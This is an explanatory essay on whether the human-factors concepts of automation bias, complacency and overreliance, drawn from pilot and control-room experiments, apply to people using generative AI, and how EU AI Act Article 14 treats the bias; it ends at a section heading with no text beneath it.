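# Do Automation Bias and Complacency Describe How People Use Generative AI?

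## What automation bias, complacency and overreliance meant before generative AI

Automation bias means using an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its possible failures warrant, so that failures go unnoticed. Both terms come from human factors research, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. Much of the early work on both concerned pilots using autopilots, alarms and electronic checklists in aircraft cockpits. Overreliance is a broader term for relying on a system more than the circumstances warrant, whatever the cause.

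Researchers and policy writers now apply the terms automation bias, complacency and overreliance to generative AI, especially to language models, which generate text or code in response to instructions. The terms do not obviously fit. A fire alarm is either on or off, but a language model may return a twelve-page report in which most sentences are true, two are false and several are matters of taste. Judging whether the terms fit requires knowing their original meanings, which were much narrower than their current ones.

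### Automation bias and its two errors

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave the standard definition of automation bias in *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots in cockpits with electronic displays. They applied the term to errors that result from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Such a heuristic, or mental shortcut, replaces reading other instruments and checking one against another. Following an automated cue is therefore not automation bias in itself. A pilot who hears an alarm, checks the engine temperature and then shuts the engine down has used the alarm as one piece of evidence among several, even if it later proves false.

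The 1998 wording ties automation bias to errors. Read literally, it excludes a pilot who obeys a correct alarm without checking anything else, even though that pilot took the same shortcut as one who obeys a false alarm. Experimenters could accept this because they needed an outcome they could count, and errors gave them one.

Researchers divided automation bias errors into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong output from an automated system. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the system did not point it out. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives a cockpit example of each. Pilots make a commission error when they shut down an engine because of a false recommendation. A pilot makes an omission error when the aircraft drifts from its altitude under autopilot, no alert sounds, and the pilot does not correct the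 drift even though the altimeter clearly disagrees with the flight plan. In both cases, evidence against the cue is available to the pilots, and Jovchevski and colleagues treat this as part of the concept.

### The engine-fire experiment

Jovchevski and colleagues begin their survey of the evidence with an experiment that simulated an engine fire. In their summary, 75% of pilots followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down the wrong engine, and 25% made the same error with a traditional checklist. The experiment was smaller and messier than readers would guess from these famous figures.

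The experiment took place in a NASA flight simulator in the winter of 1990 to compare checklists. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes twelve crews from one airline who flew a four-leg trip with one of three designs. *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994), a later reanalysis of the video recordings, gives the details. Four two-pilot crews used each design. The first was an ordinary paper checklist. The second was an electronic list on which the pilot touched each item on a screen and the computer then verified it. The third could sense about 70% of the items and marked completed ones in green, so the pilot dealt only with items that were incomplete or that the computer could not sense.

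On the last leg, just after take-off from San Francisco, an "Engine Fire" warning lit up for nine seconds and then went out, with no other sign of fire. Another aircraft reported a bird strike at the same moment. Both engines lost performance, but the right one was much more seriously damaged, so the experimenters counted shutting down the left engine as an error.

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) presents the analysis of how the crews decided. Segal reports that one of the four crews with a paper checklist shut down the left engine, as did five of the eight with an electronic one. The 25% is therefore a single paper crew. Five of eight is 62.5%, so the 75% does not match the two electronic designs combined; with four crews per design, it would fit three of the four crews that used one of them. Segal's counts are of crews, not individual pilots.

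Segal's counts are too small to support much of a conclusion. If the type of checklist made no difference and six of the twelve crews would have erred anyway, a gap at least this wide in the expected direction would turn up by chance about 27% of the time, because 252 of the 924 ways to pick the six include at most one paper crew. Segal remarks that Mosier's analysis included no rigorous statistics. Segal also reports that an expert observer in the cockpit, who did not share the later focus on the engine, gave the crews with the self-scanning list the highest marks for communication and decision making, 4.3 out of 5 against 3.88 for the paper crews. Every crew landed safely. The crews that kept both engines running had discussed more information about the state of the aircraft, as one would expect if a shortcut had replaced that discussion in the other crews. Still, the experiment is more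 useful as an example of a commission error than as a measure of how common such errors are.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives firmer numbers from a later laboratory study of 80 students. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka arranged for the aid to miss six events out of 100. Students with the aid failed to respond to 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong directives, each contradicted by the gauges or the map. Students obeyed 3.92 of these on average, and only one student obeyed none. Despite this automation bias, the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided group.

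### Complacency

Complacency is the older and vaguer term. By 1976 NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary incident reports from flight crews, used it as a coding category for self-satisfaction that may lead to a loss of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, quote that definition and add that the term remains poorly defined. It covers both a state of mind and a lapse in behaviour, and they addressed this by measuring the lapse.

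The result came from what became the founding experiment on the subject. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, presented it as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people took part across two experiments. The 1992 report describes in more detail what appears to be the main experiment, which had 24 adult participants.

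Each participant performed three tasks in a simple computer flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and watched four gauges for abnormal readings. The first two tasks were manual, but a computer did most of the monitoring. When it caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The experimenters warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

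The groups differed in whether the automation's reliability changed during the session. For one group it stayed constant, at 87.5% for half the members (the computer caught 14 of 16 malfunctions) and 56.25% for the rest (9 of 16). For the other group it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Average reliability over the session was therefore the same for both groups.

In the first block the two groups caught about the same share of the computer's misses. In every later block the group with varying reliability did better, and after the fourth it caught more than 80% of the misses, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group. Lack of skill does not explain the gap, because both groups had detected malfunctions well when they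 practised by hand. The quality of the automation does not seem to explain it either. People whose computer missed seven faults in sixteen watched it no more closely than people whose computer missed two. This surprised the experimenters, but with so few people in each subgroup they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Parasuraman and colleagues explained the pattern with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people form a fixed view of something when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if the thing keeps behaving the same way. In the 1993 paper, complacency appeared only when people had other work to do. When watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference. The experimenters had also told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks,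 so participants may have missed some failures because they were following that instruction, not because they had misplaced confidence in the automation.

A participant who misses a drifting pointer because no red light came on has also made an omission error in Skitka's sense, so complacency and automation bias overlap. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) try to join the two concepts. They accept that earlier researchers had treated automation bias as a fault of decision making, but argue that it also depends on attention, much as complacency does. They describe the two as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, which arise from the interaction of the person, the situation and the automation. They report that automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions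 do not prevent it.

Their synthesis explains why the two terms so often appear together, but the terms still differ in practice. Complacency occurs in supervisory control, where a person sets goals for an automated process, monitors it and intervenes when needed. A complacent person monitors too little over minutes or hours. Automation bias concerns a decision, and it can occur in a single moment with a single recommendation on the screen. Commission errors belong to automation bias because they require an output to act on.

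### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Neither concept is the same as trusting a machine too much. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help one reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is the behaviour of using a system's output or delegating to it. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance if conditions allow. Conditions often prevent this. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it is more trouble than it is worth.

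The students in Skitka's study show how much people's trust in an aid can differ from their use of it. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it underestimated the figure, putting it at about 81% on average. They also knew that the gauges were always right, yet they obeyed most of the aid's wrong directives. A questionnaire about their confidence in the aid would have suggested that they were on their guard, but their button presses showed the opposite. A survey of how much people trust a system therefore cannot replace a measure of how they use it.

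Lee and See describe reliance that goes wrong with two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who refused to work with automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley equated misuse with overreliance and counted both monitoring failures and biased decisions among its possible results, which makes overreliance the broader term, covering both complacency and automation bias. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms.

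The word "inappropriately" needs a standard, and Lee and See supply one for trust. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities and may lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and may lead to disuse. They also describe specificity, the degree to which a person's trust attaches to a particular function of the machine rather than to the whole machine. These concepts assume that someone can state how capable the automation is at each function. For a gauge monitor that catches 14 of 16 faults, a single percentage is enough. Without such a figure, it is harder to say when a decision to rely on a system is correct.

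Recent policy writing tends to drop these distinctions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This definition suits a general warning, but it replaces a claim about how people reach decisions with a judgment about the result. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors by an operator with an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias, because that person had no real chance to check. Under the broader definition, overworked and careless operators have the same bias, even though a remedy for carelessness would not help those who are overworked.

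### What the definitions take for granted

The classical definitions grew up together with the experiments, and they carry five assumptions that those experiments made true by design.

1. There is a discrete cue. A warning light is on or off, and a checklist item is green or white. Skitka could count 100 events and Parasuraman and colleagues sixteen malfunctions per block because each had a beginning and an end.
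2. There is a known correct response. The experimenters wrote the script, so they knew which button was right. Even in the engine-fire scenario, where Segal calls the decision problems ambiguous, they had settled beforehand which engine was the damaged one.
3. Contrary evidence sits on other instruments. Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen as the faulty aid, and a correct reading cost them a glance.
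4. The operator has training. The airline crews had professional licences and a full day in the simulator before the test began. The students were novices, but they too practised first, and Skitka told them which source of information could be wrong.
5. The task has bounds. There were four gauges, a handful of buttons and a fixed running time, and the ways in which the automation could fail made a short list.

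A generated report, program or plan departs from every one of these.

A person can rely on parts of a language model's output, rather than following or ignoring it as a single cue. Someone who asks for a report on a supplier may keep its structure, rewrite the opening, delete a section and carry over one false revenue figure. It is hard to measure how much that person relied on the output. Lee and See acknowledged that reliance is often a matter of degree, but treated it as all-or-nothing to keep their discussion manageable. That simplification loses little when the automation is an autopilot, but it leaves out most of what happened with the report. A missing cue is even harder to identify, because a report that omits the supplier's pending lawsuit contains nothing comparable to a warning lamp that failed to light.

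The correct response is often unknown, and sometimes there is none. Tests can show whether some of a program's behaviour is correct, but two competent programmers may organise the same code differently and both be right. A plan for reorganising a hospital ward has no correct answer to check it against. The staff will carry out only one version, so nobody will see how the others would have gone.

A pilot can see contrary evidence on the instrument panel, but the reader of a report has to look for it by opening the documents behind a claim or finding somebody who knows the supplier. To check code, the user has to think of awkward inputs and run the program on them. Such checks can take longer than doing the task by hand.

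The person checking the output may also have no training in the subject or in how language models fail. Many people use a language model because they lack the skill a task requires, and without that skill they have trouble seeing errors. A pilot who follows a bad checklist had the knowledge to reject it, unlike a person who accepts a faulty script without knowing how to program.

Finally, a language model has no fixed task. The same text box takes a request for a recipe, a contract clause or a script that deletes old files from a server, and good results with recipes don't reliably predict good results with scripts. Skitka's students could estimate how often their aid was right to within about 13 percentage points, but a person who uses a language model for fifty different things in a month has no single accuracy rate to estimate.

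## Whether findings from cockpits and control rooms carry over to generative AI

Researchers disagree about how far the older work applies to language models, and they mix up two claims. One is that the concept of automation bias does not apply to generated text and code, and the other is only that nobody can assume the old measurements hold there. The concept can apply even if the measurements do not. Skitka's students followed about two thirds of their aid's wrong directives. A manager who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a contract unread, with the relevant files open in another window, has taken the same shortcut, but this does not show that managers do so two thirds of the time.

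### The case for continuity

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The main one is that the more advanced an automated system is, the more important its human operator may become. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) argue that people who use language models run into the same ironies. They review studies of aviation, air traffic control and industrial plants alongside studies of people using generative tools, mostly programmers.

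The argument starts from the observation that automation moves a person from producing something to evaluating it. Someone who only evaluates a thing doesn't learn about its condition by producing it, and must build up that knowledge from outside. Human factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. Even experienced air traffic controllers lose some of it when they process information passively. Operators with low situation awareness are worse at noticing the automation's errors and at recognising situations it cannot handle.

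Similarly, some programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, said they could not use their intuition about where a bug might be because they had not written the code. One said they did not see the error immediately and understood the code less well than if they had written it.

Simkute and colleagues find further parallels in the volume of output and the loss of informal feedback. Stock traders who went from executing trades to monitoring automated ones could not keep up in real time, so they watched in less detail and missed more trades. Programmers who receive many long suggestions scan them for expected keywords instead of reading them. When automation moved paper mill operators into control rooms, they lost the smells and sounds that had helped them diagnose faults. Similarly, programmers who get their code from an assistant lose the comments and alternative answers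 they would see on a question-and-answer site.

A few studies in the review found errors closer to the classical ones. Operators in a spacecraft simulator followed recommendations without properly assessing them and missed failures as a result. In Choi and Schwarcz's study of law exams, answers written with AI help were more likely to miss hidden issues. Both expert and inexperienced advertising copywriters had too much confidence in generated drafts and did not revise them thoroughly.

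This position is strong because it depends on the limits of human attention, not on any peculiarity of autopilots. Better models do not obviously weaken it, because when a model does more of the work, its user does less and knows less about what needs checking.

The evidence is weaker than the argument, because much of it consists of what programmers said about their own habits. Parasuraman and colleagues scripted the malfunctions and could count how many people missed, but a programmer who admits to skimming code may still catch the bug by running the program. Some programmers barely read the code, while others spent so long reviewing it that they lost time. In a comparison by Vaithilingam and colleagues, people using Copilot failed to complete their tasks more often than people using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they succeeded. Lost awareness can explain both too little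 checking and long, slow checking, so it cannot be used to predict how often either will occur. Simkute and colleagues therefore give good reason to use the old concepts, but no reason to expect a particular rate of error.

### The evidence in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews research on AI capabilities and risks, and was written with guidance from more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It states the continuity position more flatly, under the heading "Automation bias persists with new AI tools", and defines the bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting contradictory information. Most of the works it cites do not measure this effect with the new tools, although the word "persists" suggests that researchers have done so.

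Three of the 16 works the passage cites clearly concern language models. One, by Qazi and colleagues, is about physicians diagnosing with a language model's help, and another, by Ohde and colleagues, is about the burden of reviewing model-generated text. In the third, people wrote with a chatbot, and both their texts and their opinions shifted towards the views it suggested. The other 13 include a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, reviews of automation bias from 2012 and 2017, and a study in which AI suggested scores for mammograms.

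Of the three, only the physician study looks like a direct test. The writing study measured opinions, which have no correct answer, and participants may have found the chatbot's views persuasive. The work on reviewing examines the effort that checking takes, a possible cause of automation bias, rather than the bias itself. The physicians were experts who had received training in AI, so even this study leaves out the many people who use a language model on subjects they do not know.

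The experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe in most detail had 2,784 participants, who reviewed suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from AI when correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The sample is large and the finding about effort matters, but each suggestion was either right or wrong, much like a reading on one of Skitka's gauges. Elsewhere in the chapter, they write that evidence of automation bias in tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025, but that sentence has no citation. They also observe that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, which is a reason for caution about applying any number from one setting to another.

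*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes a more direct comparison, in which novices inspected software requirements (written statements of what a program must do) with and without ChatGPT. They looked for "smells", signs in the wording that a requirement may be defective. With ChatGPT, they detected smells less accurately and were not significantly faster. Those who used ChatGPT for their first inspection also improved less from one inspection to the next. However, participants judged the severity of correctly identified smells about equally well with or without the tool.

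The paper offers automation bias as a potential explanation. That explanation fits the result, but others do too. People who simply accept a chatbot's answers should finish sooner, and these inspectors did not. Writing prompts and reading replies may have taken time they would otherwise have spent reading the requirements.

### Four stages of automation and the lumberjack effect

The opposing position builds on a model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. They sorted automation by which part of a person's work it takes over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, or implementing the action. In a hospital, a monitor that sounds an alert when a patient's symptoms become abnormal acquires information. Software that combines the symptoms into a diagnosis analyses it. Software that recommends a treatment selects a decision, and a pump that delivers the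 drug implements the action. A hospital can automate one stage without the others, so a doctor might make the diagnosis unaided and leave the choice of treatment to software.

Automating more stages, or automating a stage more fully, raises the degree of automation. This creates a trade-off called the "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where DOA stands for degree of automation. A higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works properly, but performance suffers more when it fails, because the operator has lost track of the situation. For example, a doctor who gets only alerts still diagnoses every patient and can carry on if the alerts stop, whereas a doctor whose system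 has been diagnosing and dosing for a week must first work out what is wrong with each patient.

Wickens and colleagues' evidence for the effect is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The harmful side of the trade-off seemed most likely to appear when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. A language model asked for a plan or a finished letter is well past that point.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that generative AI automates all four stages at once. Suppose someone gives a chatbot a folder of correspondence and asks for a letter to a supplier about late deliveries. The chatbot picks out the relevant messages, works out what went wrong, decides to ask for a discount instead of ending the contract, and writes the letter. The user sees only the letter. Because the user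 still has to send it, Pak and colleagues' name for the last stage, "action specification", fits this case better than "implementation".

Pak and colleagues point out that researchers established the classical effects with trained operators in bounded domains, whereas generative AI reaches untrained users in unrestricted ones. They consider it an open question whether the effects "persist, intensify, or transform" under these conditions. Their point is about measurements, and it doesn't support the idea that automation bias is the wrong concept for generative AI. They themselves use a classical model of automation to describe what the new systems do. Showing that the concept fails would require an argument from the definitions, for instance that generative AI use lacks a discrete cue or a correct response.

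Their caution is most persuasive where several conditions change together. Testing novices on a bounded task would show the effect of lacking training, and testing experts on open-ended tasks would show the effect of removing the bounds, but neither experiment would show how the two combine. One could reasonably guess either way. Untrained users may miss more errors because they do not recognise them, or they may miss fewer because they choose when to consult a chatbot and have not been told to concentrate on a joystick task at the same time. Pak and colleagues put the number of users at nearly a billion, which does not change how any one of them behaves but does make a wrong guess more serious.

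Their case needs qualifying because older systems also automated all four stages. An autopilot that holds altitude reads the altitude, compares it with the target, chooses a correction and moves the controls. Generative AI is new in doing this for almost any task and for anyone who asks. Describing earlier participants as trained operators also overstates their training. Skitka tested students after a practice session, and Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex real-world settings. Many of the old effects therefore come from people with brief practice on simplified tasks. Generative AI users' lack of professional training sets them apart from those participants less than it first seems, and the open-ended range of tasks is probably the bigger difference.

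Researchers have not even settled whether the lumberjack effect carries over from the laboratory to a control room. Jamieson and Skraaning tested professional nuclear plant operators using a computerised procedure system, with a manual condition and three degrees of automation. Operators did not handle failures worse at higher degrees of automation, and their situation awareness improved on the experimenters' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

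Wickens and colleagues reply that the study did not test the effect properly. The failure was a valve that did not close, but the procedure system kept working, so operators never had to manage without it. The study measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what those readings currently were. It did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance during the failure, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. These objections are substantial, especially the one about the valve, but they weaken the negative result without showing that the effect occurred. Wickens and colleagues accept that it remains an open question whether the model applies to real work.

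In a separate exchange with D. B. Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They prefer to build knowledge from the complex settings themselves. For generative AI, that would mean studying people as they use language models for their own work.

The published figures would be hard to apply to generative AI even if everyone accepted the effect. Across the experiments in the meta-analysis, the average rank correlation between degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.34, on a scale from −1 to 1. This measures how consistently performance got worse as automation increased, but not by how much. The failures were complete breakdowns, after which operators did the task by hand. The nearest equivalent for a language model is an outage, which users notice at once. A wrong answer that looks like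 the right ones is a different kind of failure, so the correlation doesn't indicate how often people would miss it.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

European law has already adopted the concept without such measurements. The current text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply them in a way that helps the people overseeing them stay alert to a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's "output". It calls this tendency automation bias, and mentions in particular systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

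"Output" can cover a warning, a score or a twelve-page report, so the definition does not depend on a discrete cue, nor does it depend on an error. It also joins two ideas that the older research kept apart. "Automatically relying" describes how a person reaches a decision, and comes close to the mental shortcut that Mosier and colleagues had in mind. "Over-relying" is a judgment that the person relied too much, but the article sets no standard for making that judgment. By referring only to a "possible tendency", the definition assumes that the concept applies without specifying how common or strong the bias is. The objection from Pak and colleagues therefore does not undermine the definition.

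The remedy is more doubtful, because Parasuraman and Manzey reported that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which makes awareness alone a weak safeguard. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exemptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Two people can check whether a face matches a name, but it is less clear what they would have to confirm in a generated report.

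Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management among the high-risk uses. A language model that assesses job applicants could fall under the article, but one that drafts a letter to a supplier ordinarily would not.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act also does not apply yet, as of December 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 14 is in section 2. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses in Annex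 III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

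## Whether automation bias requires contrary evidence within reach

The definition in Article 14 does not depend on what else a person could have consulted before relying on a system's output. Jovchevski and colleagues think automation bias requires accessible evidence against the automated cue. For example, a pilot shows automation bias by following a wrong navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the flight instruments. If nothing available contradicted the instruction, following it would be an error but not automation bias. If they are right, much unchecked reliance on language models is not automation bias, because the users have nothing at hand to compare the answer with.

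Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes the bias more loosely, as a tendency to ignore or not look for conflicting information after accepting a computer's solution as correct. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2004 version of this definition as an even stronger statement of their own condition that contrary evidence be within reach. But its wording is weaker, because people can fail to look for conflicting information even when there is none to find.

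Suppose two managers each ask a language model how much notice they must give to end a supplier contract. Both get the answer "30 days", and neither opens the contract. One contract requires 30 days and the other requires 90. Both managers show automation bias by Cummings's wording. Only the manager with the 90-day contract does by Jovchevski and colleagues' condition, although the two behaved identically and neither knew what their contract required.

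Requiring contrary evidence is too strict here, for the same reason as the 1998 definition that tied automation bias to errors. Both managers used the answer in place of a document that would have settled the question. The document has to be within reach, but it does not have to contradict the answer. Jovchevski and colleagues come close to this view when they describe one kind of automation bias as a failure to attempt verification.

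### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows a cue without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, as when a manager gives the 30 days' notice a model suggests without opening the contract, which requires 90. In the strong form, the person has attended to that evidence and follows the cue anyway, as when the manager reads the 90-day clause but still gives 30 days' notice because the model is usually right.

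They connect these forms to two explanations in the older research. On the heuristic account, people save mental effort by relying on a cue instead of searching for information. This explains the weak form well, but the strong form is harder to explain this way, because someone who has already read the clause has little effort left to save. On the overtrust account, people think a system is more capable than it is. This can explain both forms, since they may see no need to look, or may look and still side with the system.

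The two forms also involve different moral faults. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as deference, and they separately criticise deference for undermining the operator's autonomy.

Good evidence supports the weak form. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. The experimenters attributed this partly to students looking at less of the information they could have used to check the advice.

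The strong form, in which people favour the computer even with contrary evidence in front of them, is harder to demonstrate. Skitka tested for it by giving students written scenarios about an aircraft (70 students), a car (69) and a nuclear power plant (61). In each scenario a computer and a set of gauges gave conflicting indications, and the students knew how reliable each source was. Skitka scored following the computer as +1 and following the gauges as −1. The averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so the students showed no general preference for the computer when both sources were equally prominent. Skitka concluded that commission errors come from failing to check other information, not from discounting it.

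That is evidence against a strong, general form of automation bias, but individuals differed widely. In the aircraft scenario, the students' average scores clustered around two values, one favoring the computer and the other favoring the gauges. The scenarios also gave exact reliability figures, which users of a language model rarely have.

### Did the pathologists override their own judgment?

Jovchevski and colleagues take their main example of the strong form from *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-eight people with expertise in pathology estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate on screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25%, a threshold for a type of DNA test, as the true percentage.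 In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7%, a participant who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the AI's estimate led a participant to correct an earlier mistake.

The experimenters held the two rounds two weeks apart so that participants would forget the images. If they did, they did not have their earlier judgments in mind when they saw the AI's estimates. They could still see the tissue, but the experiment does not show that they reached the right answer a second time and then abandoned it.

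No one repeated the task without AI. Estimates of tumour cells by eye are known to vary widely, so some participants would probably have crossed the 25% line on a second attempt even without it. The 7% may therefore include changes that the AI did not cause. However, the 560 estimates include many for which the AI was right or the participant was already wrong, so the 7% does not measure how often participants abandoned a correct judgment when the AI was wrong.

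A later analysis of the same experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), examines anchoring, the tendency of initial information to pull later judgments towards it. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had almost as much weight as the participant's own earlier estimate. This is weaker evidence of influence than it appears, because the AI and the participant were estimating the same tissue, so even a participant who ignored the AI would tend to agree with it somewhat.

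If anchoring did occur, it doesn't fit either form neatly. An anchored pathologist does consult the evidence by looking at the tissue, but sees it differently because of the number beside it, and so may never form a contrary judgment to override. The same could happen to a manager who reads a model's summary of an ambiguous contract clause before reading the clause itself.

Jovchevski and colleagues consider another objection, that participants who doubted their own estimates may have deferred rationally. They reply that whether trust is well calibrated depends on what the system can do, not on the user's self-confidence. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy but is unsure. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with such incomes, but defers to it because it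 has generally been accurate. The officer's low confidence does not excuse deferring, because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

The example works, but the pathologists had no comparable warning about particular images. Rosbach and colleagues found that participants with more experience or more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, as one would expect if at least some deference was reasonable. AI support also improved accuracy overall. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points.

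A better case for the strong form is an experiment by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, participants judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, then received advice before making their own choice. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those whose advice to cooperate was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. The AI label therefore made participants more likely to act against a judgment they had formed moments earlier. Whether that was unreasonable depends on how good they had reason to think the AI was.

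### One answer and six chances to check it

We can test the condition more precisely by varying what the manager can use to check the model's answer about the supplier contract. In every case, that answer is 30 days and the correct period is 90.

When the contract is open on the screen, the relevant clause is next to the answer, as the gauges were for Skitka's students. If the manager does not look at the clause, this is the weak form. If the manager reads and understands it but still follows the answer, this is the strong form. The clause is little use to a manager who cannot interpret it. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explanations of a model's predictions reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones.

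**The contract is in a shared folder.** The manager could search for the clause and find it in two minutes. This is still the weak form. The mistake is more understandable because the manager must now think of looking, but two minutes is little time to spend when a supplier could claim two months' payment.

The contract has three amendments, and a lawyer needs an hour to establish which one governs notice. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if a person could recognise it as contradictory with "optimal cognitive effort given role-appropriate expertise". By that standard, the evidence is accessible to the company's lawyer but not to the manager reading alone. The manager could ask the lawyer, but the definition does not settle whether evidence is accessible when someone else has to interpret it. Not asking looks like automation bias if the contract is large, but seems sensible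 if it covers an order of printer paper.

The company deleted the contract after the model had extracted its terms, and nobody else has a copy, so the manager cannot check the model's answer. Accepting it may be unwise, but it is not automation bias, because the manager has no search to neglect and no evidence to weigh against the answer.

**The only contrary sign is inside the output.** The answer opens with a notice period of 30 days but gives it as 90 six paragraphs later. The manager can see that the figures conflict without opening another document or knowing any law. Someone who notices the conflict and acts on the opening figure without further inquiry has disregarded contrary evidence, and someone who stops after the first line has failed to look for it. The conflict is a reason to doubt the output, but it does not show which figure is correct, as the contract would. The older definitions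 were based on the assumption that contrary evidence came from another instrument, but their logic does not require that.

The manager asks the same model to check its answer, and the output again gives the period as 30 days. An observer who looked only for checking behaviour might see no automation bias, because the manager has made some effort to check. But the second answer is also an automated cue, and its error may well have the same cause as the first.

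Asking a model to check its own answer can add little, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the model answers 90% of a manager's questions about a contract correctly. When asked to check, it confirms 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A confirmation then raises the probability that an answer is right from 90% to only about 91%. A colleague who also confirmed 95% of right answers, but only 10% of wrong ones, would raise it to about 99%. The model's check is more useful if it produces the exact clause and its location, because the manager can then read the contract. A manager who accepts the confirmation alone has again relied on the model's output instead of searching the contract.

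### Where dependence on testimony begins

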